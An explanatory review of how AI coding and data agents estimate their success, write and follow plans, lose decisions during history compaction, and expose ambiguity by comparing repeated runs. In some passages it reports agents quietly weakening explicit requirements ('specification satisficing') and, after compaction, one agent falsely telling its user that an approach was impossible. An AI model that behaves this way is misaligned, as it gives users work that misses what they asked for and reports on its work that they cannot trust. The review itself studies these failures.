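Lower scores are better. An agent scores 0 if it predicts every outcome correctly with complete confidence, and 1 if it is completely confident and wrong every time. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks but always gives its chance of success as 0.8. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so its score is the average of the two, 0.34. If it always answered 0.5, it would score 0.25.

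The agent that always estimates 0.5 is well calibrated here, but its estimates are useless for deciding which tasks need attention. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success received the higher estimate. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison between feasible and blocked tasks.

### Confidence before the work starts

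In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were better calibrated than weaker ones, but there was no such trend among the Llama and GPT models.

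In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that it could complete about half of them. The model earned a dollar for a success, lost a dollar for a failure and could turn any contract down. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half, and its profits rose. It gained by being more cautious in general, not by getting better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

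If agents used their confidence in the same way to decide when to consult the manager, a cautious agent would ask more often, but not necessarily about the right tasks.

### Confidence during and after the work

A model's estimate of its chance of success does not always improve as it learns more about a task. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 real software problems and estimate their chance of success after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating their successes from their failures at the end than after the first action. Models that reasoned at length did no better than those that did not.

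*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made before, during and after the work on 100 harder software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. One agent did the task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the second agent could read the code but not change or run anything, much like an agent that looks through the code before writing an advance list. After the work, it saw the finished change to the code. In a variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

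| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after hunting for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after hunting for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

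GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were better before the work than after it, even though the later ones were based on more information. Claude's were about equally good before and after, and Gemini's were worse before, when they averaged 99%. These results therefore don't support the claim that early estimates are generally better calibrated. None of the scores in the table beats the 0.25 an agent would get by always estimating 50%.

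Early estimates also separated successes from failures slightly better than later ones in all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished code looks plausible and draws attention away from what made the task difficult.

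Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as far on tasks that the agent went on to complete. Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise in the Claude Sonnet models. The two studies used different models and tasks, and only Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself, so the direction of the change probably depends on the set-up. Neither study gives much reason to expect an agent to notice partway through that it has gone wrong.

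Overconfidence is the easier part to fix. Someone with a record of past estimates and results can rescale new estimates, for example by treating "73%" as 35%. When Kaddour and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2-Codex's later estimates, the average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't help distinguish tasks that will fail from tasks that will succeed. Overconfidence can also shrink without any gain in self-knowledge. For example, an agent that always says 80% becomes well calibrated once it can complete 80% of its tasks.

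A model may have more information about its chances of success than its text reveals. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that an agent's internal activity predicted success far more reliably than the text it wrote. A developer with access to the model's internals could use that activity to estimate the chance of success, but the estimate would still be a single number.

### What a probability of success leaves out

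Even with a perfect estimate, the manager wouldn't know what to settle. Suppose the agent correctly gives the sales report a 50% chance of being right. It may be certain about everything except refunds, which it subtracts in half its runs. Or it may face three separate choices and get each one right about 79% of the time, which also gives about a 50% chance overall (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79). One answer from the manager removes all the risk in the first case, but raises the chance of success only to about 62% in the second.

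A low estimate may also come from the task's difficulty alone. A programming task can specify every detail and still be too hard for the agent, leaving the person nothing to clarify.

The number lacks this detail because it describes the attempt as a whole. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which trains agents on the outcomes of their runs, defines an agent's confidence at any step as the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. It does not use the chance that the current step is correct, because several different actions may be acceptable at each step. This definition is sensible for predicting success, but by design it does not identify which choice success depends on.

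The meaning of a success estimate also depends on whose standard defines success. The software studies used prepared tests to judge whether the agent had succeeded, but no such test exists for the sales report. An agent that takes "sales" to mean gross sales, without considering another reading, could give itself a 95% chance of success and be right by its own standard, yet give the wrong figures to a manager who wanted refunds subtracted.

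The explanation that comes with an estimate can be more useful than the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was not knowing the exact name that the underlying browser software used for the setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the finished code, which looked sensible but failed. The missing name could have gone on a list of expected problems, and a person could have looked it up before the agent started.

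One could try to find the ambiguity using probabilities alone by asking the agent for its chance of success twice, once with the original request and once with an added instruction to subtract refunds. A large difference would suggest that the request should specify how to treat refunds. But the estimates would have to be accurate enough for the difference to be meaningful, and someone would already have to suspect that refunds were a source of ambiguity.

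## Plans as lists of coming decisions

Asking an agent to write a plan can uncover open decisions even if the prompt doesn't mention ambiguity. Someone who checks the sales request for unclear wording will probably pass over "by region", which looks clear. An agent that plans the report has to write a step such as "assign each sale to a region", which requires choosing a column in the database. The choice matters because the customer's address and the office that made the sale may be in different regions.

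Every step in a plan needs inputs, a method and a stopping condition. If neither the request nor the files supply one of these, it becomes an open question.

| Step | What the step lacks | Question for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Select last quarter's sales | Input: the dates | Calendar or fiscal quarter? |
| | Input: the table | Orders or invoices? |
| Adjust the sales | Method | Subtract refunds? If so, from which quarter? |
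| Assign each sale to a region | Method | By the customer's address or the sales office? |
| Add up the regions and check them | Stopping condition | Which published total should they match, and how closely? |

The choice of region doubles the number of possible reports from eight to sixteen. The last question instead helps check the report. If the finance department has already published a total for the quarter, a mismatch with that total can reveal that the report uses the wrong table or handles refunds incorrectly, even if nobody asked about either.

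A plan can also show people what they haven't understood about their own task. In a workshop on using AI agents for research, UCSB Library suggests that people check an agent's plan for gaps in their own understanding before they let it continue.

But a plan can also resolve an ambiguity without anyone noticing. If the agent writes "subtract refunds", the manager sees the decision but may not realize there was a choice. That is still better than a finished report that doesn't mention refunds. Some evidence suggests that agents told to plan ask more questions, but no published experiment seems to compare the decision points in a plan with those in a list of ambiguities for the same task.

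### Planning modes in coding tools

Most of the main programming agents now have a planning mode. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes or approve it, and the agent starts editing files only after approval. Google's Gemini CLI works similarly and has a tool for pausing to ask the user targeted questions, as Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin describe in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (2026). In *Best practices*, OpenAI recommends using planning mode in its agent Codex for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. Replit's agent writes an ordered list of tasks, which the user can revise, cancel or approve.

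Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes the mode that best suits the sales report. While planning, the agent can query the database but not change it, which is enough to find the clash between the two sales tables. It then writes a plan, typically of three to eight steps, with a way to verify the work. The person can edit the plan file before pressing a button to start the job.

Snowflake's agent can also suggest planning when it judges that the requirements are ambiguous. Models often miss ambiguity, so it is safer for the user to turn the mode on.

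Plan approval may be the person's last convenient chance to answer questions. One approval option in Claude Code switches the agent to its automatic mode, which Anthropic says encourages it to keep working without stopping to clarify.

Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined how the mode worked. The plan was an ordinary text file. When the mode started, the software added a prompt telling Claude to change nothing except that file, and it repeated the reminder during the session. The prompt set out four phases: understand the request by reading code and asking questions, design an approach, check it against the user's intentions, and write the final plan. The file-editing tools remained available, and Claude apparently used one of them to write the plan. On leaving the mode, Claude read the plan from the file and began work. Ronacher concluded that a person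 could get much the same behaviour, apart from the approval screen, by pasting in a similar prompt.

Anthropic now describes a stricter limit, in which the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has allowed Claude to bypass permission checks. Ronacher usually ran Claude with all permissions granted, so he may have been describing that exception, or Anthropic may have changed the software since.

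The prompt told Claude to include only its recommended approach, "not all alternatives", which makes the plan less useful as a list of coming decisions. A plan written that way shows the manager what the agent will do about refunds but not that it could have done something else. The manager can fix this by asking for the rejected alternatives at each step. Ronacher's own routine comes closer to producing such a list. He has the agent ask clarifying questions, answers them in a text editor, and repeats this until he is satisfied with the resulting file.

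### Plans that branch

A fixed sequence of steps works if the agent knows what it will find. Classical AI planning usually assumed that the planner knew the starting situation completely and that every action had a predictable result. Contingent planning does not assume this. A contingent plan includes actions that gather information, and it branches according to what the agent observes. For the sales report, part of the plan might read: "Check the currency of the chosen table. If it is dollars, add up the sales. If not, convert them first."

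Such a plan is a tree, and its decision points form a list of coming decisions, some of which arise only under certain conditions. The length of the list depends on how the decisions are connected. If a task involves ten yes/no decisions that don't affect one another, ten questions cover them all, although the answers can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways.

Now suppose that each answer leads to a different next decision. There is one decision at the first level, two at the second, four at the third and so on:

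1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

The tree has 1,023 possible decision points, but a single run follows one path and reaches only ten of them, about 1%. A complete list would be too long to read, and nearly all of it would turn out not to matter.

The person could instead answer the questions in order. Each answer removes the branches that no longer apply, so after three answers only 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible decision points remain. Ten answers are still enough, but the agent can't ask for them all at once because each question depends on the previous answer.

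Most real tasks probably fall between these extremes. In the sales report, the agent has to make decisions about the quarter, the table, refunds and the region in every run. It has to decide which quarter to subtract refunds from only if it subtracts them, and which exchange rate to use only if it uses the invoice table. The full list therefore has six decisions, and the agent faces four to six of them in any run.

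A general rule can also answer the same question on many branches. For example, the manager can write "Convert any foreign sales at the rate on the last day of the quarter" before anyone knows whether the rule will be needed, and it applies whichever table the agent uses.

### Whether agents follow the plan

A plan is useful as a forecast of decisions only if the agent roughly follows it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this in 21,120 runs of a programming agent on real software problems, using four older models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small). The standard plan came from the harness rather than the models and had four stages: explore the code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and validate the fix. They compared this plan with no plan and with six variations that removed, added, reordered or repeated parts of it.

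They scored how well each run complied with its plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's stages that the agent carried out at least once. Order is the share of stages that it started in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't include. An agent that explores the code, fixes the bug and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is 0.63.

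The models differed a great deal in how they followed the plan. Devstral-small nearly always followed the stages in order but also did work outside them. The DeepSeek models did little extra work and often skipped stages. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. When the harness repeated the plan every five steps, all four models solved more problems. With these reminders, average compliance in successful runs ranged from 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.92 for Devstral-small.

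Taking the plan away reduced the success rate of every model. Liu and colleagues concluded that a poor, incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. However, DeepSeek-V3 lost little when the plan omitted validation. Some of the worst results came from malformed commands, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote in 349 of the 497 main tasks when it wasn't told to reproduce the bug.

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently when their plan left out only the reproduction stage than when they had no plan, which suggests how an incomplete plan might do harm. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that stage. Similarly, a plan for the sales report that covers refunds in detail but doesn't mention currency might make the agent less likely to consider currency.

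But following the plan didn't always help. With a plan, each model failed between 11 and 34 problems that it solved without one. Much of that was chance, but in the cases that held up over repeated runs, the standard plan had made the model write a test to reproduce the bug. The test was wrong, and the model kept trying to pass it.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested plans that the agents wrote themselves, which is closer to the manager's situation. Three models released in 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) each wrote a plan and then worked one action at a time with the plan in view. An automatic check counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between.

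| Type of task | Runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|
| Simulated household | 22–27% |
| Web navigation (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Software problems | 12–25% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. More steps give an agent more chances to deviate, but that alone would cause a smaller drop. An agent that independently kept to each step 85% of the time would follow 52% of four-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans.

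These figures are approximate because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. On 100 household runs, the automatic check agreed with two human judges only a little more than chance (0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The two judges agreed with each other about as weakly, at 0.35.

Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that enforced the structure of the plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 48% of the household tasks when it only had its plan in view. It completed 56% when the harness held it to a fixed plan, 63% when it could revise the remaining steps after each one, and 84% when the harness divided the task into subgoals. The highest rate, 92%, came from trying several plans and picking the best outcome, which gave the model extra attempts. The rise from 56% to 63% suggests that plans work better when they respond to what the agent finds, as in contingent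 planning.

A person can't easily tell from reading a plan whether it will work. When a language model graded the quality of the household plans, its grades barely correlated with success (0.18 at most). It is therefore more useful for the manager to approve the choices in the plan, which depend on what the manager wants, than to judge whether the plan looks competent.

### Requirements that agents talk themselves out of

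Even when a requirement is explicit, an agent may consider a choice that meets it, commit to another that does not, and have a reason for finding the second one acceptable. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough.

In one of their examples, the task was to add a function that repairs incomplete data by replacing the fields that had failed and preserving the ones that were already correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which was right. It then chose to merge all the old and new data, which could overwrite correct fields. In its reasoning, it described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of its 69 tests, so the whole task counted as a failure.

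Wang and Zhang sort the reasons into four types. The agent may reinterpret the requirement, as here, assume that some of the cases the requirement covers won't arise, settle for a weaker version of it, or decide that it conflicts with another requirement. Suppose the manager said to subtract each refund from the quarter in which the customer bought the goods. An agent that finds it awkward to match refunds to purchases could instead subtract them from the quarter in which the company paid them, and decide that the difference is too small to matter.

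To find such choices, Wang and Zhang stopped agents just before they wrote any code and asked where they had concluded they could handle a requirement differently than the task stated. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one case of satisficing in 61 of 113 long programming tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided, and they don't show that the finished code would have broken the requirement. Two AI models classified the reports, and a researcher checked only those where the models disagreed.

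The agents then compared each reported choice with the task description before continuing. Over four runs, this raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44% to 50% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 53% to 57%.

The way the researchers asked made a surprising difference. Their message claimed to come from the people who wrote the task and might revise it, which put the agent in the position of an adviser. A later message admitted that this was untrue. When they asked GPT-5.6-Luna the same thing directly, its success rate was 43%, the same as with no question. They tried the direct version only once, and repeated runs of the unmodified agent varied by about three points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a manager could easily try the honest equivalent by asking, "Which of my instructions would you change, and what would you do instead?"

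### Decisions lost when the history is shortened

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the harness replaces older history with something shorter, often a summary the model writes. This process, called compaction, can remove a decision or the reasons for it.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a case in which a user asked an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B to fix a program that added stray line breaks and spaces to copied text. The agent worked out how to intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so, but compaction occurred before it had written the code. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

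The researchers repeatedly restarted the session from just before compaction and changed only how the harness shortened the history. Without compaction, the agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs. With the standard method, a summary written by the model, it did so in 13 of 35 runs. With a popular alternative that trims the history by fixed rules, it did so in 12 of 35. With the researchers' method, which keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible writing word for word, it did so in 24 of 35. On GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept to its decision in 14 of 20 runs with a version of the researchers' method and in none with the standard summary.

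The summaries often reversed what the agent had established. In 26 of its 35 summaries, Qwen wrote flatly that the agent could not intercept the copy function. Some agents then treated this claim as something they had confirmed themselves.

This was a single decision in a single session, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the method that performed best. The agent had also made the decision itself and recorded it only in its private reasoning, which all three methods removed. An answer from the manager would instead be in a user message. Woolford and Suzuki's method keeps all user messages in full, the summary rewords them, and the rule-based alternative keeps a shortened version of the first request, so it could drop a later answer.

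Woolford and Suzuki also cite research in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than descriptions of what to build. Compaction may therefore be more likely to keep "use the order table" than "don't use the invoice table".

The manager's answers should also be in the plan, not just in the conversation that led to it. Claude Code has an optional setting that lets the person approve a plan and clear the planning conversation in one step, which would remove any answer the agent hadn't copied into the plan before the work began. A plan file keeps the answers outside the context window, where compaction can't alter them, but the agent still has to reread it. The reminders that Liu and colleagues tested are a simple way to make sure it does.

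## Finding decision points by running a task several times

A person can also find decision points by having the agent attempt the task several times, which doesn't require the agent to predict anything. Software compares the attempts, and the person settles the points on which they differ. For the sales report, the agent could produce five trial reports from a copy of the database. If it subtracts refunds in two of them but not in the other three, the manager can decide how to treat refunds before the real run starts.

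### From five programs to one question

The method suits programming well, because programs are quick to run and their outputs are easy to compare. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used it to decide when a model should ask about a request for a program. Their system has four steps:

1. Generate test inputs. A language model writes a few, including unusual cases, and software makes many more through small changes, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list.
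2. Have the model write several programs for the same request.
3. Run every program on the test inputs and group the programs that give the same outputs. If there is only one group, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If there are several groups, show the model one program from each and have it write questions about the differences.

The system adds the answers to the request, and the model writes the final program. For "Write a function to sort a list of elements", the system asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, asked five here, including which programming language the user preferred, although the request already contained a line of Python.

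Suppose the agent writes five programs that total a region's sales. The test table contains sales of $500 and $300 and a refund of $100.

| Programs | Total | Treatment of the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | $800 | Ignored |
| 2 and 5 | $700 | Subtracted |

The five programs form two groups, and comparing one program from each leads to one question: "Should the total subtract refunds? In the test data, that changes it from $800 to $700." If the test table had contained no refund, all five programs would have returned $800 and the system would have asked nothing. If the programs also differed in which quarter and which table they used, there could be eight different totals, and the model would have to work out from the code which choice caused which difference.

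The system flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with Python experience answered them, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 71% to 81%. The participants could see tests with the expected outputs, so they had a more precise idea of what the program should do than many real users would. The gain also depended on worked examples in the prompts. With a simulated user, GPT-4's average success rate over four sets of problems rose from 68.0% to 75.8% with three examples, but only to 68.6% with none.

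*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a later system that groups 20 programs and uses the differences to rewrite the description automatically. The person doesn't have to answer a question, but no longer makes the decision.

### When every run makes the same assumption

Comparing runs reveals only the choices that vary between them. If every run assumes that all amounts are in US dollars, the five reports agree and no question about currency arises, even if the assumption is wrong.

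Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often a model's programs agree even when the task description is defective. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B on short programming tasks and on ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of them. All ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the defective versions. On 23% to 55% of the defective versions, all ten behaved identically and failed the original tests. The same happened on roughly a tenth of the original tasks.

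One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number. Few human programmers would have guessed this requirement, though they might have asked which types to count.

Some shared errors are unrelated to ambiguity. On competition problems, which are much harder, models agreed on wrong programs about as often when given the original descriptions as when given the defective ones, so difficulty was the likely cause.

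Richter and Papadakis also tried the questioning procedure from *ClarifyGPT*, using GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user. On the ambiguous tasks, the success rate rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% the model reached with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking any questions. By the end of the conversations, the programs for each task all agreed, so comparing them could not identify the 49% of tasks that failed.

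This is partly because the system can ask only about differences it finds between programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the system asks about empty lists. The answer makes the programs agree, but the more serious misunderstanding they share remains.

### Creating a difference on purpose

In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), a model starts by listing the points that a request leaves open, instead of waiting for runs to differ. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point and proposes an input to try. Software runs both programs and keeps the input only if the results differ. The person then sees both results and picks one.

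One ambiguity in writing a function that computes the volume of a sphere is how to handle a negative radius. Two programs that handle it differently can be told apart by running both with a radius of −2, where one reports an error and the other returns −33.51, but not with a radius of 3.5, where both return the same volume.

This procedure can expose the dollar assumption even if it appears in every run. The model can write one program that adds the amounts as they are and another that converts them first, then run both on a table with a sale in euros. The two totals give the person a concrete example of how the choice can change the result. But the model will do this only if it has listed currency as an open point, so the procedure still depends on the model's ability to name open points in advance.

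To test the procedure, Mitsui made 40 short programming tasks, each with one planted choice and a reference program for each option. Ordinary tests often failed to reveal which option a program had taken. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that one reference program would pass and the other would fail.

Reviews of finished work did even worse. A model that reviewed the request, tests and code together named the planted choice in 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed only the request, it named the choice in all 30, but it typically listed seven points, and only 17% of the points across these reviews concerned the planted choice.

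With the full procedure, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that separated the reference programs in 37 of the 40 tasks. The recorded input tested the intended choice in 34 tasks for Claude and 36 for GPT-5.5. In one of the failures, the input exposed an unrelated bug in a reference program. Only 37% to 40% of the points the procedure confirmed concerned the planted choices, although some of the others may also have been real open points. Claude Sonnet 5 drafted the tasks, so the planted choices were ones that a model can recognize. Results would probably be worse for choices that models tend to overlook.

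The person's answer can also serve as a test of the finished program. In one task, both models followed a rule to preserve a number's type when it was the only rule. When Mitsui added eleven more rules, including one to reject invalid input, both models treated 3.5 as invalid and returned an error. In five attempts, neither model identified the conflict between the two rules, but running the recorded example revealed it immediately. The manager could likewise keep the small test table and check that the final code returns $700.

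### Reading the assumptions in one attempt

A model can also look for assumptions in a single finished program. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, defines an implicit assumption by three conditions:

- The request does not state it.
- The program behaves as if it were true.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave in a meaningfully different way.

The third condition requires only that an alternative exists, even if no run chose it. So if the code adds up amounts without checking their currency, a model that reads the code could point out the assumption that they are all in dollars, even if every run makes that assumption.

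Wu tested this on 180 programs, using a reference list of 676 assumptions written by GPT-4o. Excluding GPT-4o, the best result came from combining two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Their harmonic mean of precision and recall was 0.82 when they only had to find an assumption of the right type, such as one about error handling. It fell to 0.66 when their description also had to match the actual decision.

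In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, reading the finished code scored 0.59, while questions a model would ask before coding scored 0.37. This suggests assumptions are easier to find in finished work than to predict, but the comparison favored reading the code. The reference list covered only the choices in one particular program, so a good question about a choice that another run might make would count as wrong. GPT-4o had also produced the list with the same prompt that scored 0.59. A plainer request to list the assumptions scored only 0.41.

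### Differences that do not matter

Comparing runs can also produce too many questions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same software problem with the temperature set to zero, which should remove nearly all randomness. Their outputs matched for the first 93 tokens (words or word-pieces) and then diverged. Small differences build up, so almost any two long runs will differ somewhere.

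Comparing actions and results is therefore better than comparing wording. In Yagubyan's experiment, fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word. Many differences in the details passed to tools were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Differences in which tools the agents called, and in what order, were more informative. Where the choice and order of tools were most consistent, agents completed 90% of runs correctly, compared with 61% where they were least consistent. For the sales report, software could compare the regional totals and ignore differences too small to matter to the manager.

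Even disagreement between programs can be a poor guide to ambiguity. In *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) labelled 155 chart requests and judged 57% of them ambiguous. They then compared several automatic measures of ambiguity, mainly using GPT-4o. One measure counted the function calls and settings shared by sampled programs, treating fewer shared elements as a sign of more ambiguity. Another had the model rate each request's ambiguity from 1 to 10, with a list of ambiguity types to consult.

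They scored each measure by how well it separated requests with a given type of ambiguity from the rest, where guessing would score 0.5. The comparison of programs averaged 0.44 and the direct rating 0.58, so neither was much use. The paper doesn't report this score for its simplest measure, the number of distinct programs. One likely problem is that the code for a chart can vary without changing the picture, while several programs can all use a default colour that the user doesn't want.

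Even a small difference between runs can lead to a useful question. When asked to highlight part of a chart in red, GPT-4o wrote some programs that made the highlight 30% opaque and others that made it 50% opaque. GPT-4o pointed out this difference to a simulated user, who wanted the highlight fully opaque, and the success rate on that request rose from 67% to 97%. A question about a difference between runs should therefore let the person answer "neither".

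### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent faces a choice between two options and picks the first with probability *p* in each run. The chance that *k* independent runs all make the same choice, and so fail to reveal it, is:

chance = *p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the agent subtracts refunds in half its runs, there is a 6% chance that five runs will all treat refunds the same way and miss the choice. If it subtracts them in one run in ten, the chance of missing the choice is 59% with five runs, 35% with ten and 7% with 25. A few runs are usually enough to find a choice that divides the runs evenly, but finding one where the agent rarely picks the alternative takes many more.

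Richter and Papadakis calculated that about 300 identical results would give 95% confidence that at most 1% of further runs would differ. Generating one program for each of their 378 short tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $1.30. Ten programs per task cost about $13, and 300 would have cost about $391, or roughly a dollar per task, which may be acceptable for an important function. For an agent task that costs $10 per run, 300 runs would cost $3,000.

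Software can save money by starting runs one at a time and stopping at the first difference. If the agent subtracts refunds half the time, finding a difference takes three runs on average. But the first difference may concern only one of several open choices. In the basketball forecasts that Reber and colleagues studied, five runs revealed an average of 61% of the distinct cruxes found in nine runs.

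Using several models may help more than adding runs of one model. Mitsui cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues on ambiguous programming tasks, in which two programs from different models behaved differently on 57% of inputs, about twice the rate for two programs from the same model. Some of the extra differences probably came from mistakes rather than ambiguity, and different models can still make the same assumption. Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but its effect is modest. When Richter and Papadakis raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of original short tasks on which GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed on a wrong answer fell from 15% to 10%. İnan and colleagues found that very high temperatures also added minor differences between programs.

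### Tasks that are too long or risky to repeat

If a task has lasting effects, such as cancelling a flight, the trial runs need a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment where the agent's actions affect nothing outside. This is fairly easy for the sales report, because the agent can work on a copy of the database. It is harder for a task that depends on other people's replies, because someone has to simulate them, and the simulated replies may lead to different decisions than real ones would.

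The trial runs could also stop early, for example just before the first action the agent cannot undo. How much this reveals depends on when the runs diverge. In Yagubyan's short tasks, most first differences came within two steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 51% of tasks, but Claude's and GPT-5's on only 4% to 6%. Very short trials would therefore miss most differences between runs of the stronger models.

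Early differences are also poor predictors of which answers will be wrong. In the same experiment, agreement at the second step separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.49 to 0.60, little or no better than guessing. Agreement between final answers scored 0.62 to 0.78. In the sales report, the agent may find the tables and select the quarter before it deals with refunds, in which case a two-step trial would not reach them.

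If someone already suspects that a particular step is a decision point, the agent can run once up to that step, save its state and continue several times from there. Woolford and Suzuki restarted a session in this way to study compaction. This avoids repeating the earlier steps, but it can't reveal choices the agent made during them.

The agent could instead write several short drafts of the work. Five plans take much less compute than five full runs, but they may all include the step "add up sales by region" without specifying whether to subtract refunds, which hides the disagreement. Five draft database queries would be more revealing, because each query has to either subtract refunds or not. The person can run the queries on a copy of the data and compare the totals. Mu and colleagues' method doesn't suit programs that take complex inputs, such as images or files, or that return no value,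 so for a long report it makes sense to draft only the parts that calculate figures.

Drafts can also be written in formal logic. Mitsui describes an experiment by Hall and Eiers in which a model translated each of 64 requirements for medical devices into logic five times. Software then checked whether the translations were equivalent and found more than one meaning for 12 of the requirements. Mitsui suggests that logic may reveal disagreements that do not appear in code, but nobody seems to have compared the two on the same requirements.

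## Training models to foresee problems and ask about them

Running the sales report five times shows where the runs differ, but each new task needs new runs. Training could do most of this work once, because a model that has learned from the outcomes of many past runs might predict the outcomes for a new task without running it repeatedly. Researchers have trained models to forecast behaviour, to forecast failure and to ask good questions, but a model that does one of these well may not do the others well.

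### Forecasting what other runs will do

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a model to read one finished run and predict how often other runs on the same problem would reach the same answer. They ran OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering, ten times on each of 4,500 problems and labelled each run with the share of the other nine runs that agreed with it. If seven runs answer "true" and three answer "false", each "true" run gets 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 and each "false" run gets 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22. They then trained a copy of OLMo to predict this number from the problem, the reasoning and the answer.

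For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same prediction task on the same runs without being trained for it. The table shows how well each ranked the runs from least to most repeatable, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship to the actual order.

| Problems | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to check against Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
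| Logic puzzles | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| All together | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

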